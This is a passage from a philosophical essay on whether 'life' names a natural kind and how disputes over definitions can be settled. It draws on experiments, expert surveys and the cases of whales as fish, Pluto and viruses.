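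The fourth experiment tested whether people think any feature is necessary for life. Participants read about entities that scientists had recently found or produced, which had only two of three features (cells, reproduction and nutrition), and rated how far they agreed that the entities were living beings. Beisbart and Reuter analysed the answers of 264 people, about a third of whom had read about entities without cells. Of that third, 36% denied that the entities were alive, 52% agreed that they were, and 12% chose the midpoint. Participants were more willing to accept entities that took in no nutrition as alive than entities without cells, but the difference in ratings between entities without cells and entities that did not reproduce could easily have been due to chance.

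So, as Machery would have predicted, the experiment found no feature that most people treat as necessary. But Beisbart and Reuter think that people still treat life as a natural kind. On their account, people recognise living things by features such as growth, and assume that these things share an underlying nature that scientists can discover. People currently suppose that this nature involves cells or organic matter, but would change their minds if scientists found otherwise. This explains why the features people name first differ from the ones they think every species has. Beisbart and Reuter accept that their data don't rule out a family resemblance, like the one Wittgenstein saw among games, but point out that a family resemblance gives no reason to expect this difference.

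Beisbart and Reuter's explanation is plausible, but it would have fit either result of the fourth experiment. If most participants had refused to call things without cells alive, this would have supported the claim that people take cells to be part of life's nature. Since most did not refuse, Beisbart and Reuter can say that people are willing to revise that belief. In a better test, researchers would tell participants that biologists had discovered what makes organisms work as they do, and then describe something that grows and reproduces but works quite differently. If participants refused to call it alive, they would be using 'life' as Putnam thought people use 'water'. None of the four experiments gave participants this choice. All the participants were also native English speakers recruited online, and people who trust biologists less might answer differently.

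Beisbart and Reuter also claim that if scientists showed conclusively that life is not a natural kind, the everyday concept would be empty and people should discard it. This is hard to believe, because if biologists announced that oaks and elephants had no underlying nature in common, hardly anyone would conclude that nothing had ever been alive. Haukioja's account of 'water' suggests a better answer. On that account, the word can still refer to something else if there is no single underlying structure. Similarly, if organisms have no single nature, people can go on using 'life' for things that share enough of the familiar features.

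### What experts say

If ordinary speakers leave it to scientists to say what life is, it matters whether scientists agree. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked researchers from biology, physics, computer science and engineering to define life in about three sentences, and analysed 68 answers. One answer was "Living Cells and All Their Constructs", another was that life is information that can replicate itself, and a third was that something is alive if things that consider themselves alive consider it alive too.

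No theme appeared in as many as a third of the answers. The most common was self-organisation and similar processes, followed by energy and information. In 57% of the definitions, whether something is alive did not depend on an observer, and 54% treated life as a matter of degree. Daniel McShea, for example, suggested that earthworms are probably very alive, viruses much less so and hurricanes only a little.

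Bender and colleagues then had three language models score each pair of definitions from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete agreement). They used the average scores to sort the definitions into eight groups. The two largest groups contain 45 of the 68 definitions. One is about agents that maintain themselves and pursue goals, and the other is about systems that use energy to organise themselves. The groups are not very stable. Using only one model's scores gave between 7 and 11 groups, depending on the model, and all three models agreed on whether two definitions belonged in the same group for only 54% of the pairs.

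Bender and colleagues conclude that definitions of life form a continuous landscape, and that we should stop treating the definition of life as a problem of sorting things into two classes. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because definitions can vary by degrees even if the things they are meant to define do not. People's accounts of water probably also varied by degrees before chemists had a theory of molecules, but that had no bearing on whether water was a single substance.

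The survey is more useful as evidence about deference. Bender and colleagues chose the respondents themselves and do not claim that they represent any field. Still, these experts give many different answers when asked what life is, whereas chemists agree on what gold is. On Putnam's view, 'life' could still have a definite extension, since he thought the word 'water' already excluded XYZ in 1750, when no expert could have said what water was made of. But experts have not yet agreed on a nature that could settle which things are alive.

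Machery's argument implies that experts' definitions should differ mainly between disciplines, because he expects scientists within one discipline to resolve their disagreements as it progresses. Bender and colleagues did not test whether their groups followed disciplines. An informal survey at Lund University in Sweden provides a little evidence against Machery. It asked 40 professional biologists whether viruses are alive, and they split almost exactly in half, although they presumably knew much the same facts about viruses. The survey itself is unpublished, but Abbott and Persson report its results in a 2026 article, *The problem of defining life*.

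### Mice, viruses and snowflakes

Abbott and Persson, a biologist and a philosopher, propose defining life by family resemblance rather than by necessary conditions. Something would count as alive if it were similar enough overall to other living things, even if it lacked some of their features. Some features could count for more than others.

To try this out, they collected about thirty criteria for life from textbooks and articles, including growth, metabolism, genes and the ability to die. They then chose 32 things, among them humans, mice, yeast, sperm, viruses, snowflakes and memes, and decided which criteria each one met. Some of these decisions were difficult, such as whether a bacterium has purposes, or whether genes control the development of a red blood cell, which has no genes when mature.

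A statistical program then sorted the 32 things by similarity into two main groups, using no information about which of them people usually consider alive. One group contained all the undisputed organisms, together with sperm, red blood cells and plastids, the parts of plant cells that include chloroplasts. The other contained the clearly non-living things and the viruses. Sperm and red blood cells met 14 or 15 of the criteria, and viruses met 12 or 13, so the disputed cases in the two groups differ very little.

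Abbott and Persson also tested whether the criteria could predict which things are alive. They first had to decide how to classify seven disputed cases, such as viruses and sperm. When they counted all seven as non-living, either feeding or homeostasis (keeping a steady internal state) alone was enough to classify all 32 things correctly. When they counted all seven as living, their statistical model classified only 14 of the 32 correctly. They take this to suggest that more information will not necessarily help to separate life from non-life.

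The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because 24 of the 32 things counted as living in that test, so someone who called everything alive would have been right 24 times. The correlations that Abbott and Persson report also imply that a single criterion, having genes, would have sorted 30 of the 32 correctly. The model probably failed more because it used many overlapping criteria on a few examples than because of anything about life.

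Feeding and homeostasis separated the living from the non-living perfectly, but only after Abbott and Persson had classified viruses, sperm and red blood cells as non-living. Someone who thinks that viruses are alive will reject that classification, and nothing in the statistics supports it. Abbott and Persson call their results preliminary and hope that researchers will repeat the exercise with other criteria and examples.

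They also found that the criteria most likely to apply to unfamiliar life, such as order and adaptation to the environment, were among the worst at telling familiar living things from nonliving ones. Snowflakes, for example, are orderly but not alive. A definition that works well on Earth may therefore be of little use elsewhere.

We cannot tell from similarity alone whether living things share a nature. Chess and football resemble each other, and a program could probably separate games from non-games fairly well, but nobody would infer from this that games have a hidden structure. Abbott and Persson take no position on whether life is a natural kind.

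### A word that aims at a nature

Alvarado (2023), in *¿Es la vida una clase natural?*, argues that 'life' works as Putnam thought 'water' does. People attached the word to organisms around them and have since used it for whatever has the same nature. His evidence is that people kept using the word through great changes in what they believed life was, including a breath that fills the body, the working of a machine and a special vital force. If 'life' had meant any of these, people who rejected that theory should have concluded that nothing was alive. Yet translators readily use 'life' for the Greek *bios*, even though Homer's biology may seem odd to us.

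This is good evidence against the view that a theory of life gives the word its meaning, but weaker evidence that the word stands for a natural kind. A word can keep its reference while theories change if people go on applying it to much the same things. Greek doctors blamed many diseases on an imbalance of fluids in the body, and we still translate their word as 'disease', even though infections, genetic disorders and vitamin deficiencies share no underlying structure.

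Alvarado also agrees with Cleland that no ideal definition gives the meaning of the word 'life', but he argues that life itself may have a real definition, which is a statement of what a thing is. Philosophers have used 'definition' in this sense since Aristotle. Alvarado thinks that a real definition should result from a theory of life and not come before it. Cleland also wants the theory first, so they disagree less than it first seems, but she doubts that any formula could sum up the theory.

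A real definition has to do more than list what all living things have in common. Alvarado, following the philosopher Kit Fine, gives the example of a cat. It is necessarily true of every cat that 2 + 3 = 5, because the sum is true whatever else happens, but this is no part of what a cat is. A thing's nature should explain its more obvious features. So even if every organism consisted of cells, biologists would still have to show that this explained why organisms grow, feed and reproduce.

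Alvarado assumes that life is a natural kind and does not try to prove that organisms share one nature. He grants that the word "life" might turn out to name no kind, or more than one. People can intend to name a kind that does not exist, as they did with "phlogiston".

### Butterflies and lichens

Dupré (2025), in *The Meaning of 'Life'*, thinks there is no such kind. He argues that organisms are processes rather than things. A process has to change to persist. Erosion, for example, ends when the coastline stops changing. Trillions of chemical events are going on inside even a sleeping dog, and if they stopped, the dog would be dead.

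Dupré gives three reasons for this view. First, organisms have to keep taking in energy to stay as they are. Second, they go through life cycles. An egg becomes a caterpillar, then a pupa and then a butterfly, and we count these as stages of one organism. If someone turned the parts of a computer into a sculpture, by contrast, we would say the computer no longer existed. Third, most organisms depend so closely on others that it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins. A lichen, for example, is a partnership between a fungus and photosynthetic microbes, and Dupré thinks whether it is one organism or many depends on why we are asking.

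These are good reasons to think that organisms are processes, but they don't show that organisms have no nature in common. Burning is also a process, and chemists can say what it is even though two flames can merge until nobody can count them. Similarly, people may disagree about how many organisms a lichen contains without doubting that all of it is alive.

Dupré's stronger argument is that living things are too diverse to share a nature of their own. He thinks any property general enough to cover all of them, including any on other planets, will also cover things that are not alive. As he describes it, a proposal by the physicist Sara Imari Walker counts a thing as alive if its assembly index is above 15. The index is roughly the number of steps it takes to build an object from simpler parts. Large numbers of objects with such a high index are very unlikely to arise by chance, so they are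 a good sign that there is life somewhere. But a smartphone also has a high index and isn't alive. Explorers who found complex objects on another planet would still want to know whether the objects were alive or had been made by living things.

Dupré also does not think that a common origin is enough to give living things a shared nature. All life on Earth comes from one evolutionary process, but sculptures and tubes of toothpaste are both made by people, and we learn little about either from that fact.

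Dupré's argument counts against the proposals he discusses, but superficial differences are a poor guide to whether things share an underlying nature. Chemists discovered that burning, rusting and breathing, which seem to have little in common, all involve something combining with oxygen. Biologists have not made a comparable discovery about all living things, and Dupré gives reasons to doubt that they will, but he does not show that it is impossible.

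He also asks why anyone should care whether a virus is alive, since we already know a great deal about what viruses do. He thinks that if we met aliens, we would want to know whether they were conscious or intelligent, and would lose interest in whether they were alive. This is reasonable if he is right that living things share no nature. But if they do share one, we could infer a good deal else about something from the fact that it is alive, just as a jeweller who learns that a metal is gold can predict how it will behave.

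### Features that belong together

In 2013 the philosopher Antonio Diéguez took a position between Alvarado's hope for a real definition and Dupré's denial that living things form a kind. He argued that life is a property-cluster kind, as described by Richard Boyd, with features such as metabolism, growth, reproduction and a boundary. Such a kind requires no single feature, so it can include a mule, which can't reproduce, and a dried seed, which has almost no metabolism until it gets wet. Alvarado accepts that life might turn out to be a kind like this.

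Boyd's proposal differs from Abbott and Persson's family resemblance because he thought that the features of a natural kind occur together for a reason. For life, part of the reason may be that some of the features depend on one another. Without a membrane, a cell would lose the chemicals that its metabolism produces, and without metabolism it would have no materials to copy itself. But a single mechanism is unlikely to explain why all the features that bacteria, oaks and elephants share occur together. The philosopher Matthew Slater has suggested a weaker requirement for kinds in general. The features need only occur together reliably enough that finding some gives us good reason to expect the rest, whatever the cause.

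The features of living things on Earth tend to occur together. A biologist who finds something with a membrane and a metabolism can expect it to have genes too. But all known organisms probably descend from a common ancestor, so their features would occur together even if none depended on the others, just as cousins may share a surname and a crooked nose. To find out which features depend on one another, biologists would need to find organisms with a separate origin or show in the laboratory that one feature can't last without another.

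If the features do support one another, living things share a kind of nature, and people could use it to correct their judgements about what is alive. Crystals of some metal salts, dropped into a solution of sodium silicate, send up branches that look like plants. They grow, but they have hardly any of the other features, so a person who took them for living things would be wrong. But the shared nature would not settle every case. Something might have about half of the features and still be neither clearly alive nor clearly not alive, even after research had explained exactly how it worked.

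## Which disputes over definitions inquiry can settle

If two people know exactly how something works and still disagree about whether it is alive, they may be disagreeing only about the word. The American philosopher William James gave a famous example of such a dispute in *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture he published in 1907. His camping party was arguing about a man who moves quickly round a tree to see a squirrel on its trunk. The squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, but the party disagreed about whether he goes round the squirrel.

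James answered that it depends on what 'go round' means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel is always facing him. The campers already agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so they had nothing left to argue about once they had separated the two meanings.

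In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word in it means. On this definition, the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between some people and a factual one between others. If the campers had agreed on what 'go round' means but some of them had thought the animal was a mouse, their dispute about whether the man went round a squirrel would have been factual.

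One party to a verbal dispute can also be wrong. Suppose that all the campers use 'go round' to mean whatever English speakers generally mean by it, and that this is the compass sense. Anyone who denied that the man went round the squirrel was then mistaken about what the phrase means in English, even if they knew exactly how the man and the squirrel had moved.

The parties don't need definitions either. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* insists that the whale is a fish, and then explains that it differs from other fish in having lungs and warm blood. As Chalmers points out, the narrator need not disagree with the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus about what whales are like, even if neither could define 'fish'.

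### Taking the word away

It is often hard to tell whether two people mean different things by a word, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require them to say what they mean:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with any obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about. It has to be part of the original dispute, so that agreeing about it would at least help them agree about the rest.
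3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can now discuss that sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

When it isn't clear whether the new disagreement is itself verbal, they can bar another word and try again.

Two jurors who disagree about whether the defendant is a murderer usually also disagree about something they can state without the word 'murderer', such as whether he was holding the knife. The case of Burge's patient, who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, is more complicated, because he and the doctor disagree partly about what 'arthritis' covers. But if the patient also thinks that the disease in his thigh is the same one he has in his wrists, they can disagree about that without using the word, and an examination might settle it.

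People can still disagree about a hidden nature when they stop using the disputed word, so this test need not favour Locke, who suspected that most disputes were about words, over Putnam, who thought that people can be wrong about what 'water' covers. Suppose that two people in 1750 argue about whether the liquid in a bottle from Twin Earth is water. They can still ask, without saying 'water', whether it is the same kind of liquid as that in the lakes, and a chemist might one day find out. But if they both knew its composition and how it behaved in every experiment, it would be hard to find anything left to dispute except the word.

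A follower of Putnam could insist that they still disagree about the liquid, since one of them thinks it is water and the other does not. Chalmers accepts that there may be a correct answer, but he thinks it matters only to someone interested in language, because people who already know everything else about the liquid would learn nothing more about it by learning which word applies.

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends replacing the word with two new ones. Suppose one biologist says life is self-maintenance and another says it is Darwinian evolution. They could call these 'life-1' and 'life-2' and see whether they still disagree. If they agreed about every case, including that a mule has life-1 but takes no part in life-2, that would suggest their dispute was verbal. But one of them might think that nothing complicated could have life-1 unless its ancestors took part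 in life-2. Benner holds something like this view, and chemists can test it.

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same method popular with general readers in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). In its example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Without the word 'sound', Albert says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations, and Barry says that it causes no auditory experiences. Both statements are true. Both men would expect a recorder in the forest to pick up the same thing when the next tree fell.

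Looking the word up would not have helped them. In *Disputing Definitions*, also by Yudkowsky, each man finds an entry in the same dictionary that supports him. Yudkowsky remarks that dictionary editors are "historians of usage, not legislators of language". If people use a word in two ways, a good dictionary records both.

### Words with no substitute

The test can go wrong when a language has no other words for what the parties disagree about. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is 'good'. Its speakers could disagree about whether an action was good, but if we barred the word, they could not state their disagreement. The test would then wrongly classify their dispute as verbal.

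Chalmers thinks this happens in English with a few very basic words, which he calls "bedrock". Two people might agree about everything a mouse's brain and body do but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. If we bar the word 'conscious', they can ask whether the mouse has experiences, but that is nearly the same question. He thinks they still have a real disagreement, while philosophers who think consciousness consists in what a brain does would say that nothing is left to disagree about. So to find out whether the dispute is verbal, people may first have to settle what consciousness is, which is what they were arguing about.

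Anyone losing an argument about a word could claim that the word is bedrock. Chalmers thinks this claim is rarely plausible. It isn't plausible for 'fish' or 'planet', and it isn't very plausible for 'alive'. Biologists once argued about whether organisms contain a vital force, but they could state that disagreement without the word 'alive', by asking whether ordinary chemistry could explain how an embryo develops.

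### When a word is worth arguing about

People sometimes have good reason to continue a dispute even when it is called merely verbal. If a law forbids torture, for example, what happens to a prisoner may depend on what counts as 'torture'. But calling a dispute merely verbal seems to imply that the parties should stop, as Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*.

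Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe two cooks who taste the same chili. One says it is spicy and the other says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and no existing rule fixes how hot a dish must be to count as 'spicy'. But cooks tend to stop adding chili once everybody calls a dish spicy, so their argument about the word is also an argument about whether to add more. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word in conflicting ways to promote different views about how to use it. They give a similar account of people who knew all about the racehorse Secretariat's speed and the races he had won, but argued over whether he was an athlete.

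Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, distinguish metalinguistic negotiations, which concern how a word should be used, from disputes about how people do use it. A survey could show that most English speakers don't call horses athletes, but not whether they should. The right standard may also change with the setting. A scientist may want a word to match a division in nature at work, but may want it to be convenient at home.

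Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real disagreement about values. The two cooks could agree to call the chili 'spicy', and one of them might still want it hotter. They could also have argued about adding more chili without using the word at all. Negotiating over a word is therefore sometimes a roundabout way of arguing about something else, and Chalmers's test can help people notice when this happens.

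Scientists often choose more openly how to use a word. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out four criteria for a good explication, the replacement of a vague word by a more exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases. It should be exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria allow. Carnap didn't require close similarity, and he was willing to sacrifice some similarity to make a concept more fruitful.

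One of Carnap's examples was the everyday word 'fish', which he thought had once meant roughly 'animal that lives in water' and so had covered whales. Zoologists found that cold-blooded animals with backbones and lifelong gills have far more in common than water animals in general, so they built a new concept around those features. According to Carnap, they changed a rule of language rather than correcting a factual mistake about whales, although factual discoveries gave them a reason for the change. LaPorte likewise thinks that scientists made "Whales are mammals, not fish" true by stipulation rather than discovering that it had been true all along.

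### Solomon's ministries

If people can choose where a category ends, how far do the facts limit their choice? Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, defended the freedom to choose in his 2014 essay *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories*. He imagines somebody telling King Solomon that whales are not *dag*, the Hebrew word for fish, but *behemah*, or beasts. Solomon has a ministry for each, and the *dag* ministry has the people who know about boats, so it makes sense for it to handle whales. Alexander thinks Solomon has made no mistake, because his category was never based on anatomy or ancestry. He compares the boundaries of categories to national borders, which can serve people well or badly but can't be true or false.

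The blogger Zack Davis replied that a category also has to help people predict things, and that nobody can choose how well it does so. He grants in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* that the old category of sea creatures may have been good enough for sailors, but he thinks people who have learned more about animals can see where it went wrong. He considers the objection that dolphins plainly resemble fish, and that non-biologists have no reason to care about dolphins' ancestors. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes a similar argument from Soares, who thinks 'fish' naturally stands for all "the swimmy creatures" and that pedants shamed everyone into forgetting this.

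Davis answers that ancestry explains much more than habitat does. Dolphins and sharks have a similar shape because both need to move fast through water. Dolphins and cows share lungs, milk, warm blood and many details of their DNA, most of which have nothing to do with where they live. Someone who groups dolphins with cows will therefore make better guesses about features that nobody has checked yet.

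This is a good reason for biologists to group animals by ancestry. But which predictions matter depends on who is making them. Solomon wants to know where to find the animal and what equipment to send, and 'lives in the sea' predicts that better than 'feeds its young on milk'. Alexander can accept that some categories are more useful than others for understanding the world. He and Davis disagree about whether a benefit unrelated to prediction, such as making people happier, can justify moving a category's boundary. For scientific words, Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness supports Davis. It is less clear that the criterion should apply to legal terms, whose purpose may be to tell people what they have to pay for.

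### The whale in court

In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a whale was a fish. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, state law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in New York, to protect the public from contaminated oil. Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil. James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty of $25 a barrel, and Judd replied that whale oil wasn't fish oil.

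The historian Burnett (2009) describes four groups whose knowledge of whales was relevant to the trial: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen, and merchants who traded whale and fish products. Each group had a plausible account of what a whale was, suited to its own work and interests. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers cited scripture and presented evidence that people commonly understood 'fish oil' to include whale oil. The jury found for Maurice after fifteen minutes.

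Observers had already established that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020), in *On Whales and Fish*, report that the jurors did not question that whales are mammals, and that Maurice's lawyers did not deny the zoological facts. If the court had barred the word 'fish', the two sides would have had little left to dispute about whales.

They would still have had a question about usage, which evidence could help to answer. Most people in 1818 probably called whales fish, but there was evidence that merchants distinguished whale oil from fish oil as sharply as molasses from sugar. The judge told the jury to acquit Judd if they found either that whales were not fish or that whale oil was not fish oil, so the merchants' usage could have been enough to acquit him. A survey of speakers could not have shown which group's usage the law followed, so the jury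 had to consider what the law was for and whom it addressed.

Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña explain why the verdict can seem both wrong and reasonable by comparing 'fish' with two other words. Doctors once pronounced people dead who could have been revived, and we say those doctors were mistaken, even if their use of 'dead' was normal at the time. They had always meant to pick out an irreversible condition, and they changed their tests when they learned more about it. 'Fruit' works differently. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables, which were subject to import duty, or fruit, which was not. Everyone agreed that a tomato is botanically a fruit, but the court relied on how cooks and shoppers use the word and ruled that tomatoes were vegetables. Few people think the court was mistaken about tomatoes.

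In 1818 'fish' seems to have been more like 'fruit'. A doctor who sees a patient revive takes back the word 'dead', but the jurors heard what naturalists had discovered and still counted whales as fish. If what a word covers depends on how speakers would correct themselves, this is some evidence that anatomy did not determine what the jurors' word covered. The evidence is limited, because the jurors were interpreting a law and not just talking about animals, and Mitchill clearly used the word differently.

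Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña think that 'fish' has since become more like 'dead', so that people now find it hard to accept that whales were ever fish. They attribute this change to the success of Linnaeus's classification, pressure from oil merchants, and a growing feeling that it is wrong to treat whales as goods. Dupré goes further in *Are Whales Fish?*, writing that whales *were* fish until people stopped, for bad reasons, calling them that, and that they are not fish now because nearly all educated people are confident that they aren't. A review of LaPorte's book points out that experts did not press the public to change its use of 'jade' in the same way.

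Ancestry alone does not put whales outside the fish. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout, so any complete branch of the tree of life that contains both trout and lungfish also contains cows, whales and people. A letter in *Inference* reports that some evolutionary biologists now use 'fish' for such a branch, and complains that they are changing the word for nearly everyone else. By that definition, whales are fish. Someone who wants 'fish' to cover trout and lungfish but not whales needs a further criterion, such as having gills for life.

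While Judd was asking for a new trial, New York's legislature avoided the question by passing a law that limited inspection to fish *liver* oil. The judge took the change to confirm that the old law had covered whale oil, and Judd lost again.

### Pluto

When astronomers discovered Pluto in 1930, they counted it as the ninth planet. Later observations showed that it has only about 0.2 per cent of the Earth's mass and shares its region of space with many other icy bodies. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of one of these, later named Eris, which seemed to be larger than Pluto. They could call both bodies planets, or neither, but it was hard to justify counting only Pluto.

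In August 2006 members of the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet in the solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails only the last condition. A few hundred of the union's thousands of members voted.

Observation settles Pluto's mass, its shape and what else is in its region of space, so nobody voted on those. Before 2006, people clearly counted Pluto as a planet, but mostly because it was on the list they learned at school. That list had changed before. The ancient Greeks counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, and nineteenth-century astronomers counted Ceres, the largest asteroid, for several decades. It is hard to find a settled intention in this history that could have decided between a rule about roundness and a rule about orbits.

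Chalmers uses Pluto as a clear example of a verbal dispute, since astronomers who agree about Pluto's properties seem to have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word 'planet'. He thinks they were debating how they *ought* to use it. But the facts still gave them reasons to prefer one use over another. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated in 2006 that each of the eight planets has thousands of times the combined mass of everything else in its orbital zone, while Pluto has less than a tenth. No body in the solar system is near the middle of that gap. This supports Davis's point, because a line drawn there marks a real difference in how these bodies formed and how they affect their surroundings.

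The gap doesn't force the choice. Many planetary geologists care more about whether a body is round than about what shares its orbit, because a round body is likely to have had an active interior. Pluto has mountains of ice and a huge glacier, so for their purposes it belongs with Mars. They can call it a planet without disputing Soter's calculations.

### Viruses

Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, as those surveyed at Lund did, but they agree about most of what viruses do. A virus particle has no metabolism outside a cell, but inside one it uses the cell's machinery to copy itself. Viruses also have genes and evolve.

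Everyday usage is little help in deciding whether viruses are alive. People talk about killing viruses with soap, and doctors call a vaccine "live" if the viruses in it can still multiply. But someone who calls a vaccine live may mean only that its viruses haven't been inactivated, and may still deny that viruses are living things.

If we bar the word 'alive', some disagreements disappear and others remain. Biologists can still disagree about whether viruses descend from cells that lost most of their parts or began as stray pieces of genetic material, and evidence from genomes can count for or against each view. Other disagreements also involve the word 'virus'. The French biologist Patrick Forterre argues that the virus particle is only a stage in a virus's life, rather like a seed, and that an infected cell making new viruses is the living form. A biologist who says that viruses are not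 alive is usually talking about the particle. The two may therefore agree about particles and infected cells, and disagree mainly about which of them to call the virus.

It would still be too early to treat the rest of the question as a choice. Astronomers in 2006 knew the main facts about Pluto's orbit and neighbours, but biologists don't yet know whether the features of living things support one another. If these features do, biologists could ask whether viruses take part in that arrangement or only exploit it. A clear answer would give people who use 'life' for a hidden nature a reason to include viruses or leave them out. If there is no such arrangement, or if viruses fall somewhere between taking part and exploiting it, researchers can include or exclude them as suits their work. Someone who studies evolution has good reason to include them, and someone trying to build a self-maintaining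 cell has good reason not to.

### A procedure and its limits

The three cases suggest an order in which to deal with a dispute over a definition:

1. Set the word aside, and investigate whatever the parties still disagree about.
2. If only the word is left, find out what speakers intend it to follow, mainly from how they correct themselves when they learn more. If they follow familiar features, a function or an agreed rule, evidence about usage can show what the word covers.
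3. If they intend the word to follow a hidden nature, investigate whether the things they apply it to share one. If they share exactly one, use it to decide new cases.
4. If they share several or none, choose a boundary that suits the purpose, and say openly that it is a choice.

The second step fails if speakers have no settled intention. The experiments on 'water' suggest that people give weight to both structure and appearance, and different groups may use different criteria, as the naturalists and the jurors did in 1818.

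What speakers would say can even depend on what they happen to see first. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña retell a story about islanders who use the word 'ave' for birds, the only flying things they know. If they first see an aeroplane in the air, they call it an ave and conclude that not all aves are alive. If they first see one on the ground, they don't call it an ave, and when it takes off they conclude that other things can fly too. Either way, they think they are using the word as they always have. An investigator who asked them before any aeroplane arrived could not have found out whether the word would come to cover aeroplanes.

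At the third step, investigators may disagree about what counts as a single nature, as they do over heavy water. For 'life', they also have no example that arose separately to compare with the organisms on Earth.

The last step requires people to agree on a purpose, and often they don't. A merchant who wanted to avoid an inspection fee, an official who collected the fee and a naturalist who wanted a better classification each had a reason for where to draw the boundary of 'fish'. A judge, who must go by the purpose the law was written to serve, has less freedom than any of them. Once people get used to a boundary, they may also forget that it was chosen and think those who drew it elsewhere were simply mistaken about whales.
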